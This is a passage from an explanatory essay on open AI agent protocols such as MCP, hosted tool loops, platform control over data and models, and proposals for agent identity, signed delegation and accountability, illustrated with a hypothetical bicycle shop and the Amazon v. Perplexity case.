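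The same servers also help Anthropic's competitors, but there might have been far fewer of them if Anthropic had kept the protocol private. According to Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer quoted by GitHub, all the platforms had tried their own plugins and extensions, which "just didn't get much traction". OpenAI later built ChatGPT's connectors on Anthropic's protocol. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI donated to the foundation, also began with a practical need, because OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to have a predictable place to find a project's instructions.

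The other founders also have products to sell. Google's Richard Seroter said in the launch release that new technology needs shared standards to become widely adopted, and Google rents out the computers that much of that technology runs on. Brad Axen of Block, the payments company behind Square, told VentureBeat that MCP would let Block's customers build systems that read emailed appointment requests and book the appointments.

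Companies also had reason to hand their protocols to a foundation because doing so could reassure competitors and customers. VentureBeat notes that until Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it could have steered the protocol to suit itself or stopped investing in it, which would worry any competitor that relied on it. GitHub says that neutral governance makes MCP a safer choice for large companies. Anthropic gave up little day-to-day control through the donation, and the same maintainers stayed in charge of MCP. According to the project's announcement, the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps full control of its technical direction.

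The Stack reports that the eight top-tier members each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. This is a trivial sum for the largest of them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), or about $350,000 every six minutes.

The Linux Foundation describes its role as providing a neutral home. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, said that open governance would let the projects grow with transparency and stability. But the foundation also has a financial interest. An anonymous commenter quoted in InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* said that foundations under its umbrella earn money from conferences, courses and certifications, and doubted that MCP was mature enough to support such a business. An anonymous comment alone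 is weak evidence, but the launch release advertised sponsorships for an MCP conference in New York.

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning "strategic market openness", meaning that a company opens something valuable because doing so serves its other goals. The paper quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's software, Meta can more easily add new inventions to its products. Zuckerberg was talking about models, and Meta's later behaviour shows that such a motive does not guarantee continued openness. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, its 2026 model.

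A commercial motive may keep a company investing in an open protocol for longer than goodwill would, and it does not make the protocol worse. It also suggests which parts the company will leave closed. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a developer that decides how open to make its model while a business customer decides how much to invest in adapting it. More openness attracts customers by making the model cheaper to adapt, but if they can reuse what they learn or build, a competitor's model also becomes cheaper to adopt later. The paper is about models, but the same trade-off would lead a company to publish the protocol that brings in new tools and keep closed the memory that makes customers reluctant to leave. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2025, when it adopted MCP but gave outside developers no access to ChatGPT's memories.

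### What has to be true

The argument works only if rival hosts exist, the formats carry what matters to the customer, and hosts use their powers.

Supporters argue that cheaper connections make it easier for rival hosts to enter the market. There is also some choice among hosts of the same model. Rijo reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, so the shop's supplier could leave Anthropic and rent the same Claude model from Amazon. That switch would be unusually easy because the model that reads the shop's instructions would stay the same. But the resellers are limited rivals to Anthropic. They would presumably lose the model if Anthropic withdrew it, and they are closely tied to Anthropic, which owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing. A shop that wanted to be independent of Anthropic would need a different model, but nearly all of the 30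 agents in the 2025 index relied on one of three model families.

It is largely an assumption that the formats cover what matters. The n×m arithmetic includes connections between applications and tools, but not the connection between an application and its model, or the customer's memory and logs. Many companies have copied OpenAI's Chat Completions interface for sending prompts to a model, but nobody had fully specified it when the foundation was launched. In *Agentic AI Foundation*, Willison (2025) said that this was the project he would most like to see from the new body. As InfoQ quotes him, there were already "dozens of slightly incompatible implementations", and he wanted a written specification with a test suite to check compliance. A supplier that changes models may therefore have to rewrite some of its software even if all its tools use MCP.

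Supporters also mostly assume that hosts will use their powers. Shevlane shows that a host can monitor and refuse its customers, and his GPT-3 example shows that one company did so when it had few competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Linux Foundation did not discuss these powers when they announced the Agentic AI Foundation. GitHub's account comes closest when Toby Padilla, who leads GitHub's work on MCP servers, says that a registry of servers lets companies control which ones their staff adopt. That does not help the public supervise those companies.

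Easier switching may also make hosts less willing to use their powers. A host that refuses a customer loses a fee, and if the customer can move over a weekend, a competitor soon collects it. When moving took six months, a host could be strict without losing much revenue, but it loses more as better formats make moving easier.

Shevlane's comparison with alcohol suggests a solution. Off-licences compete hard on price, but a fifteen-year-old refused by one gains nothing by trying another if the law binds them all and is enforced. A law could protect the bicycle shop's approval step in the same way, but the law would then be responsible for much of what supporters credit to closed infrastructure.

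## The case that control stays with whoever runs the service

Even where rival hosts exist and the law holds them all to the same standard, each host decides which data leaves its servers. Moure and colleagues want companies to adopt MCP widely, but they argue that it cannot create competition by itself. An MCP server usually passes requests to a service's API, the interface through which outside software requests data, so it can deliver only what the API provides. The company that runs the service decides what the API provides and can later change it.

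HTTP and SMTP, the open protocols behind the web and email, let anyone launch a browser or a mail service, yet Google came to lead in both. Moure and colleagues attribute this to better products and the links between Google's applications. In AI, they expect a similar advantage to come from context, the conversations, files and preferences that a system gathers as people use it. More context improves the answers, better answers attract users, and those users supply more context.

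### Losing access and getting too little

Moure and colleagues use the term "access risk" for the danger that a service will shut its API or make it much worse. Reddit, Twitter and Meta have closed APIs or started charging for them. Glean is a company that makes workplace data available to AI systems. Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion limited what Glean could fetch from their products while launching products that compete with it.

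Context-depth risk is harder to notice, because the API stays open but leaves out the most useful data. Meta personalises its own chatbot with people's Facebook and Instagram history but does not give other developers the full profile it has built from that history. The bicycle shop would have the same problem if its webshop platform let any agent read past orders but let only the platform's own agent see predictions of who will buy next.

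Access risk may shrink as agents improve. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, point out that an agent can operate a website as a person does, so closing an API no longer keeps software out. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. But many services forbid automated access in their terms, and Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages. Depth risk would remain even if agents got past these defenses, because an agent can read only what a page displays, and a company need not display everything it has inferred about a user.

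MCP also doesn't prevent a company from losing access to the model itself. In June 2025 Windsurf, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, lost nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it bought directly from Anthropic, with less than a week's notice, according to *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) from Cognition, which bought Windsurf that July. Other Claude resellers could not immediately supply enough capacity, so Windsurf removed direct access for free users and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of the normal rate. Anthropic still served Windsurf users who connected their own Anthropic accounts.

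Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) also quotes him on a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again by 16 July, about six weeks after the cut.

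Anthropic withdrew access to protect its market position rather than the public. Refusing to supply a competitor is ordinary business, and Kaplan's explanation is plausible. But supporters of closed infrastructure want hosts to have this same power, and nothing about closed infrastructure limits its use to protecting the public.

A similar restriction followed in January 2026, when Anthropic barred developers at its competitor xAI from Claude, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reported that in April, Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through outside tools such as the agent OpenClaw, though subscribers could still pay for that use separately. Limited capacity probably explains some of this, but customers who lose access have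 the same problem whatever the reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold.

### How the tool loop moved to the provider

A model can only output a request to use a tool. Other software has to carry out the request and return the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. Whoever runs that software can record or stop each action.

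At first, the developer's program usually managed the exchange between the model and its tools. It sent the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model replied with a proposed call, and the program ran the tool and sent the whole conversation back with the result. A developer could change model providers without changing much code, as the newsletter Asimov's Addendum notes in *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*.

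OpenAI's Responses API, released in March 2025, can run the loop on OpenAI's servers instead. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe how this works:

1. The developer's program sends a prompt and a list of tools. The list can include OpenAI's own tools, such as web search, and, since OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025), remote MCP servers.
2. OpenAI's service combines the prompt with the earlier conversation and instructions for the tools.
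3. The model proposes an action, such as a search or a command.
4. The service carries it out, either on OpenAI's machines or by calling the MCP server.
5. The service gives the result to the model and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the model produces a final answer.

A developer can still write a custom tool. In that case the service hands control back at step 4, and the developer's own software runs the tool.

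There are good engineering reasons for the change. An agent may call dozens of tools before it answers, and under the old arrangement every call meant sending the conversation back and forth. Coffey and Mital (2025), in *Why we built the Responses API*, also report that, in OpenAI's measurements of its own product, GPT-5 scored 5% better on a test of tool use with the new interface because it kept its reasoning from one step to the next.

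The hosted loop favours the provider's own tools because they run closer to it. OpenAI's web search runs on the same servers as the loop or near them, while a call to another company's MCP server must travel to that server and back. If each trip took an extra fifth of a second, an agent that made fifty calls would lose ten seconds. Asimov's Addendum predicts that developers will drift towards the faster tools, although it gives no measurements of the delay or any drift. As a remedy, it suggests letting developers run their MCP servers in the provider's cloud beside the agent. None of the major providers' hosted agents allowed this at the time.

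A hosted loop can also make an unfinished task hard to move to another provider. OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning from developers. Coffey and Mital give competition as one reason and the risk of showing users harmful or invented content as another. When a conversation grows too long, the model compresses it into an encrypted item that the developer cannot read. In a public thread reported by VentureBeat, Mital wrote that developers can store the encrypted reasoning themselves, so OpenAI does not have to. But a competitor's model could not read it, so the new provider would have to start again from the readable part of the record.

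Google's Interactions API, which became generally available in June 2026, works in a similar way. Google now calls its older interface, generateContent, "legacy". Çevik and Schmid, in *Interactions API*, promise that the older interface will keep getting the main Gemini models, but they expect advanced features for long-running agents to appear increasingly only on the new one. Developers who stayed on the older interface would then miss those features, even though Google had removed nothing they already used.

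The hosted loop also affects the bicycle shop's £50 rule. The supplier's gateway could hold every large refund because the call passed through it. If the supplier moves to a hosted loop, the call goes straight from the model provider to the payment company. The supplier can keep its check only if it deliberately makes the refund a custom tool or routes the call through its own gateway.

A host can also add controls. Xu and colleagues describe a checkpoint that limits which websites an agent's workspace can contact and hides real passwords from the model. The provider also decides how long it keeps records. Google's *Interactions API* documentation says that paying customers' interactions are available for up to 55 days, so a complaint in June about a refund in March could not be checked unless the supplier had kept its own copy.

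Some of this has become more open since Asimov's Addendum wrote about it. Google added remote MCP servers to its managed agents in July 2026 (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026, *Expanding Managed Agents in Gemini API*). In November, Google's documentation for the same interface still listed remote MCP as unsupported for Gemini 3 models, although Google Search and Google Maps were available as built-in tools.

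The hosted loop itself now also has an open specification. Open Responses' *Specification* closely follows OpenAI's interface and defines one request format that any provider could accept. Providers may add their own tools, but the specification warns developers not to assume that a session containing a provider's own record types will work elsewhere. Its example is a record of an OpenAI web search, so even one search with a provider's own tool can make a session hard to move.

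### The Apps SDK and its return to the standard

OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for putting other companies' interfaces inside ChatGPT, at first departed from the common standard and later mostly returned to it. The bicycle shop could have used the kit to show customers a picture of each brake set with a button to order it. Asimov's Addendum found that the kit worked with any MCP server but required new client features, which OpenAI had documented poorly and had not intended other companies to copy. The shop's ordering tool would have worked in Claude, but without the pictures and buttons.

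People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-source project MCP-UI then proposed a shared extension, MCP Apps. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* dates ChatGPT's support for it to February 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI had made it the standard way to build interactive apps for ChatGPT, and that Claude and several code editors also supported it. In July OpenAI deprecated one of its private settings in favour of the shared one.

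OpenAI's *Add UI to your MCP server* now tells developers to build on the shared standard first and then add features specific to ChatGPT, such as its file handling, pop-up windows and payment sheet. But in a post on OpenAI's forum, *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a developer who wanted to use only the shared standard reported that some of the app's resources did not appear without an OpenAI-specific security setting.

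OpenAI returned to the shared protocol within months without being forced to, which is evidence against the view that a large company will inevitably fragment a protocol once it controls a popular client. The payment sheet is more worrying in the long run. It is still in private beta for selected marketplaces, and OpenAI recommends that other sellers link to their own checkout. But if customers come to expect to pay inside the chat, a shop that wants their business will need a feature that works only in ChatGPT.

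### What standards bodies can do

Mark Nottingham began work on RFC 9518, a document on centralisation, as a member of the Internet Architecture Board. In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, Nottingham (2023) recalls that he was optimistic that standards would make a difference, but concluded that they have no power if nobody implements them. He also found that centralisation removed from one place tends to appear in another.

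In the RFC, Nottingham defines centralisation as a state in which one entity, or a small group, has exclusive power to observe, capture, control or extract rent from an Internet function. A standard can let many companies provide the function, but it cannot make them do so or remove the economies of scale that favour a large provider. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets users of different services message each other if their operators allow it. Many of the largest operators do not, because they prefer to keep their users.

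Nottingham still thinks standards bodies can help. They can standardise the features companies use to hold on to customers, such as the format of a contact list on a social network. Adoption would be voluntary, but legislators who wanted to make it compulsory would have a workable specification to refer to. Standards bodies can also make the core of a standard useful enough that nobody needs private extensions. SOAP, an older protocol for connecting programs, did so little by itself that vendors could require their own extensions, which favoured the vendors with the most market power. MCP Apps follows Nottingham's advice for displaying information, but not yet for payment.

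He also wants standards to limit intermediaries, so that one joins an exchange only when a party has chosen it and sees only what it needs for its task. Encrypted web connections limited network operators in this way, which could once read and alter the pages they carried. Encryption would not work well against the host of a model because the model, unlike a network operator, has to read what it receives, including a tool's results, to choose its next step. A standard could still restrict what the host stores afterwards, though someone would have to check that the host complied.

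Nottingham was writing for himself, not for the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose standards he discusses. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) surveys three decades of research on web agents and reaches a similar conclusion, that further progress depends less on protocol design than on regulators, standards bodies and payment networks. In the 2000s, researchers hoped that websites would label their data so that any program could interpret it. The labelling was too expensive, and today the model does the interpreting. If that happens inside the model, it also happens on the host's servers, where a protocol has little influence.

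### Where the profit goes

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that when one layer of an industry becomes a commodity, and buyers no longer care whose version they get, profit moves to a neighbouring layer where products still differ. Nottingham cites him to reassure companies that fear their customers could easily switch, since those companies can specialise in another layer. The same argument is discouraging for anyone who hopes that open protocols will weaken the large AI companies.

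Moure and colleagues apply a version of this argument to models. They think models are becoming a commodity, so profits will go to the applications with the best context. They cite Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose between models and went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual revenue in 18 months. But that figure is revenue before Cursor pays for the models it offers.

Windsurf's reaction to losing Claude is evidence against the premise that models are a commodity. If they were, the loss would have been a minor nuisance, since Gemini was available at a discount. Instead, Windsurf protested publicly and said it had always been willing to pay for Claude. This weakens the claim that applications will collect the profits, but it strengthens the broader argument of Moure and colleagues that an open protocol leaves power with whoever runs the service.

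Christensen's claim works better as a description of where companies put their effort. MCP is free to everyone, and the companies that support it have built hosted loops, memory and payment features around it. Google did much the same with its own apps on the open-source Android system. Neither Moure and colleagues nor Asimov's Addendum breaks profits down by layer, so they don't show whether these features earn the profits. The claim also can't be used to predict which neighbouring layer will benefit. A tool protocol has the model and its loop on one side and the services that hold the data on the other, and the claim would fit either outcome, so it is more useful as a reason to check both sides than as a forecast.

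### Required access and open weights

Moure and colleagues would require major platforms to share a user's data, free of charge, with any accredited developer the user chooses. They would start with the companies that EU law designates as gatekeepers and the largest model providers. They base the proposal on Europe's open-banking law, but bank records are standardised, whereas regulators would first have to define the "core user context" of an AI system. Someone would also have to pay for the extra traffic. Marro and Torr think that agents should pay the same fees and follow the same usage limits as human developers, but such fees are hard to reconcile with free access.

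Marro and Torr propose a different remedy for dependence on AI companies. They warn that agents might free users from closed APIs only to tie them to a particular model, and write that "open-source agent frameworks and models represent the best defense against vendor capture". They argue that outsiders could then inspect the training data, the prompts and the rules for choosing services, and check whether an agent favoured its maker's business partners. Open weights alone would not allow all of this, because many developers release the weights but not the training data. But nobody can take away a model that someone has downloaded, a protection that Marro and Torr stress less.

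These remedies solve different problems:

| Problem | Required access to user data | An open-weight model run by the user |
|---|---|---|
| A service closes its API to a competitor, as with Glean | Reopens it for the user's data | No effect |
| A service keeps its inferred profiles, as Meta does | Helps only if the rule covers inferences | No effect |
| A developer stops selling its model to a customer, as with Windsurf | No effect | Prevents the loss, if an open model is good enough |
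| A hosted loop keeps a task in encrypted form | Could require a readable export | Avoids the problem, since the user runs the loop |
| Someone uses an agent to do harm | The host can still cut them off | No host can cut them off |

The last row is the main objection to open weights. Marro and Torr describe Akirabot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write spam and posted it on more than 80,000 websites. OpenAI could close the account behind such a program, but if the operator had downloaded a model instead, no AI company could have stopped the program from writing more spam. Marro and Torr propose signed permissions for agents, software that checks each action against those permissions, and a switch that halts an agent when it breaks the rules. These would protect a user whose agent goes wrong, but a spammer who runs the whole system could remove them.

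The bicycle shop has six staff and would probably not run a large model on its own computers. It could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company and, if that company raised its prices, rent the same model from another. Switching would be about as easy as changing resellers of Claude, but the open-weight model's developer could not withdraw it from the hosting companies.

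## The case for building accountability into the protocol

Required data access and open weights would each change a customer's position towards a single host. A third view concerns tasks that cross several hosts, each of which sees only its own part. Its supporters argue that even a careful host cannot answer for the whole task, so the messages must carry proof of who authorised an action and within what limits. They would build into the protocol some of what MCP and A2A leave to each host.

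### An order for brake sets

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop tells the shop's agent to buy 40 brake sets for at most £800. The agent uses A2A to hire a purchasing agent run by a sourcing company. That agent picks a wholesaler and orders through the wholesaler's MCP server, entering 40 as the quantity. But the wholesaler sells this model in cartons of ten, so 400 sets arrive. The wholesaler accepts no returns and bills the sourcing company £8,000, and the sourcing company passes the bill to the shop.

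Any of the three companies behind the order could be at fault. The shop's agent may have left out the £800 limit when it wrote to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent may have overlooked the limit or misread the unit. The wholesaler may have described its quantity field badly. Even if all three keep good logs, each has only part of the story:

| Host | What its log holds | What is missing |
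|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent supplier | The owner's instruction, the message to the purchasing agent, the task number and the reply "order placed" | The wholesaler's name, the tool's description and the order itself |
| The sourcing company | The incoming message, its model's steps, the tool's description and the order for 40 | The owner's original instruction, and whether anyone at the shop approved the purchase |
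| The wholesaler | The sourcing company's access token, the order for 40 cartons and the invoice | The shop, its owner, the £800 limit and everything the agents wrote to each other |

The supplier knew the limit and the wholesaler knew the price, but neither knew both. The sourcing company could have compared the two only if the shop's agent had passed the limit on. The sourcing company's log is also the only one that links the shop's task number to the wholesaler's order number. If the company has deleted the finished task, as A2A allows, the shop may be unable to show which order was its own.

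Ordinary logins do not close this gap. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an access token belongs to one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity across services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. The wholesaler can trace its token only to the sourcing company. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions want records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. In the brake order, the supplier holds the record of what the person intended, and the wholesaler holds the record of what the agent did.

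### Attribution, interaction and response

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared protocols and technical systems outside an agent that affect how it interacts with others. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which apply to all drivers, whereas much AI research resembles driver training. They say this infrastructure has three functions.

Attribution connects an agent's actions and properties to the agent, its user or someone else. An agent could carry an identifier linked to a company, along with certificates about, for example, which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. If a bicycle shop's agent placed an order with a wholesaler, the identifier would let the wholesaler know that the order came from the shop.

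The second function, interaction, shapes how agents deal with others. An oversight layer detects actions that need review and lets someone step in, as the shop's old host did with refunds above £50. People may stop reading review requests if they get too many. A separate channel for agents would let a website suspend them during an attack without shutting out human customers. Commitment devices such as escrow hold both sides to a deal. In the shop's case, a third party could have held its money until the shop confirmed the quantity.

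Response means detecting harm and remedying it. A rollback would cancel the brake order, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Sellers may resist, because they cannot plan their stock if customers often reverse orders, and users may supervise their agents less if they expect somebody else to undo the mistakes. Incident reports matter most for agents that people run on their own computers, because no host monitors them. Companies that deal with such an agent can report what it did, though nobody can trace the report to a responsible person if the agent was anonymous. These reports partly address the worry that nobody can supervise a downloaded model.

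Chan and colleagues class oversight layers and rollbacks as useful to the first company that builds them, and identifiers as useful only once many other parties recognise them. A supplier can therefore sell an approval step today, but it gains little from issuing identifiers that no wholesaler reads. If this is left to the market, companies will probably build controls that stay with the host before they build ways to pass evidence to other parties.

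### What a signature proves

Evidence passed between companies usually relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a text and that nobody has altered it since.

With signed delegation, the brake order would go like this:

1. The owner signs a statement that the shop's agent may spend up to £800 on brake sets before midnight.
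2. The shop's agent sends this to the purchasing agent, with a second signed statement that passes on the permission.
3. The purchasing agent attaches both statements to its order.
4. The wholesaler's server checks the signatures and checks that the second statement grants no more than the first. It then compares the £8,000 order with the £800 limit and refuses.

The evidence that would have settled the dispute prevents the loss instead. But the signatures cannot prove that the owner read the statement, or that the agents used the permission sensibly. If the purchasing agent had bought 40 sets of the wrong brakes for £780, every signature would still have been valid. A limit on total spending is also hard to enforce this way. If the agent placed a £700 order with each of two wholesalers, both would see a valid permission for £800. A payment company or some other party would have to see both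 orders to prevent that, and the task would then depend on a host again.

An identifier tied to a responsible party works like a car's number plate. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying the legal identity of a person or company and then connecting it to an agent or its actions. The identifier may need to refer to one customer's copy of the agent, with its own history and tools, because two customers can use the same software very differently. A genuine identifier proves that a register connected this agent with that company, but not that the company was at fault or can pay the £7,200 by which the order exceeded the budget.

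When an agent visits a website without using an agent protocol, its operator can still sign each web request, and the website can check the signature against a public key that the operator has published. This proves which operator's key signed the request, but not which customer was behind it or how the agent will behave. Such signing was still rare in 2025. The usual alternative is a user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself, but any program can send a false one.

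Revocation withdraws a permission before it expires. If the owner cancels the permission for a purchase, the wholesaler finds out only when its server next checks whether the permission is still valid. Checking before every order is safest, but it can let whoever keeps the list of cancelled permissions learn where the shop buys its parts. Permissions that last only a few minutes reduce the need for a list, though the agent must keep asking for new ones. A check shows only that nobody had cancelled the permission by that moment, and cancelling it after an order is placed does not undo the order.

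### Work at NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

Standards bodies have already produced many of the parts, but most of their work on agents is easier to apply inside one organisation than between strangers.

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a project that would use commercially available products to demonstrate identity systems for AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) listed existing standards that the project might use, including OAuth, which MCP uses to grant access; OpenID Connect, which adds information about who has logged in; and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. They also asked basic questions, such as how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, how to keep logs that nobody can tamper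 with, and how to connect an action to a person's approval.

The project would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources. A company could use its results to control its own purchasing agent, but the wholesaler would still need another way to judge an agent it had never dealt with. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, Galluzzo (2026) said in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session held while the demonstration was still being planned. In an August post drawing on those comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems "have plagued identity management systems for decades". A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

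The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published a standard for exchanging tokens in 2020. It lets a token list the parties that have passed on a permission, which partly answers Chan and colleagues' complaint about OAuth. However, servers are allowed to consider only the current party when deciding on access, and the earlier ones are listed only for information. The IETF also published a standard for signing web requests in 2024, and its Web Bot Auth working group has been adapting this approach for bots and agents. OAuth 2.1, the version that MCP follows, was still a draft when NIST published its paper.

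In its submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, described a mismatch between the fine-grained control people expect and the identity systems organisations have installed. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* calls for a "trust fabric" that checks credentials automatically, limits what agents can do and traces their actions to accountable parties. The foundation asked NIST to recommend emerging standards instead of imposing detailed rules, arguing that overburdened teams would cut corners. It suggested transaction tokens, among other measures, which carry information about the user and the request from one service to the next. The IETF designed these tokens for services within one trusted domain, so they would help the sourcing company follow an order through its own systems more than they would help the shop.

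### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even a finished standard would not require a website to admit an agent that identifies itself. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says Perplexity declined to adopt a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

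Amazon sued Perplexity under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar Californian law. Chaffer recounts in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that Amazon accused Perplexity's Comet of falsely identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon also alleged that Comet's weaknesses put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Comet was acting with its user's authority. In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that stays pending appeal kept it from taking effect.

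On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that Comet's assistant was a tool, not a person. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers.

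Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The underlying lawsuit can continue in the district court.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can also still restrict agents through its terms of service. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them.

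The result also depends on where the software runs. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers may be treated differently from Comet, which sends its requests from the customer's laptop. This distinction is odd for accountability purposes, because the company's servers choose the next step in both designs.

Platform-controlled identification lets Amazon decide which agents may enter its store and how they must identify themselves, while another shop can set different rules. Portable identification gives an agent credentials that any shop can check. Chaffer, who wrote before the appeal ruling, thinks Amazon is right to insist on identification, but that the user's delegation should determine whom an agent acts for and the platform's permission should determine where it may act. Chaffer's proposed "know your agent" standards would cover the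 agent's identity, the person or organisation behind it, the limits of its authority, and a record of its behaviour.

This is a sensible division, but it would not have ended the dispute. Amazon did not want Comet in its store, so a perfect credential would have made Comet easier to block. An agent's developer has little reason to label it honestly if websites use the label to block it. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, argued that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would undermine competition. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. But Amazon's security concerns may be genuine, and a rule that forced it to admit every identified agent would remove a defence against dangerous ones. Portable identification probably needs a rule about the grounds on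 which a website may refuse an identified agent.

### Surveillance, small developers and false identities

If signed records link every purchase to a person, the companies that handle it can learn a lot about that person. Chan and colleagues accept that less anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage unusual ideas, and that attackers could use leaked activity logs to choose targets. But they argue that the link to a person need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep the name and release it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or a credential could show only that some real person is responsible.

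An intermediary would also help the sourcing company, which may not want the wholesaler to learn who its customers are. But the intermediary would know everyone's name, and Chan and colleagues leave open who could ask it for a name and on what conditions. They also say that identity binding will not suit every use. It would be reasonable to require a name for an £8,000 order but not for checking a shop's opening hours.

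Small developers could lose out even though signing a request is easy, because getting others to accept the signature is hard. Chan and colleagues expect companies with large existing networks to have an advantage, even over smaller rivals with better technology. If the big online shops admitted agents from only six approved operators, an independent developer with valid signatures would still be shut out. However, one portable credential should be less work for a small developer than a separate arrangement with every platform, just as MCP saves work on connections. This would help only if platforms accept credentials from any issuer that meets published conditions.

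False identities are harder to deal with. Criminals can steal an identifier or register one through a shell company, and certifiers can be careless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman that found websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Web certificates have a related limit, since they confirm a website's domain but not its owner's honesty.

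Defenders can reply that identity checks do not have to be perfect to make fraud harder. Chan and colleagues describe someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. Tying each account to a verified person would have made that scheme much more difficult. The reply works best for frauds that need many identities, since a thief who needs only one can steal it.

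### Questions of fact that divide the three cases

Supporters of open formats on closed infrastructure assume that work mostly still functions after it moves to another host, while those who stress the host's control expect it to lose much of its quality. Accountability in the protocol would not help with this, because a signature shows who acted but not how well they did.

The cases also differ on whether hosts are held responsible for conduct. If they are, protocol-level evidence matters mainly for tasks that involve several companies, like the brake order. Otherwise, customers and courts need evidence that does not depend on a host's goodwill, even when only one host is involved.

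People also disagree about whether formats will stay open. OpenAI's return to a shared standard for chat interfaces is encouraging, but its payment feature suggests they may not. Identity systems would add another way to close a market, because a company that controlled the list of accepted agents could exclude competitors even if every message format remained open.

Finally, all three cases depend on what law can achieve. Structured access relies on rules for hosts, required data access needs a regulator, and Chan and colleagues expect that accountability for incidents will probably require some government intervention. The remaining dispute is whether regulators can enforce both a right to leave and a minimum standard of care at every host, or only the right to leave.

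## Do agent skills still work after a move?

Agent skills are a good test of whether work still functions after a move, because researchers have measured how well they perform with different models and harnesses. Most agents can also read them, so if the bicycle shop's returns skill does badly at a new supplier, the reason is unlikely to be an unreadable file.

### Most agents read the same file

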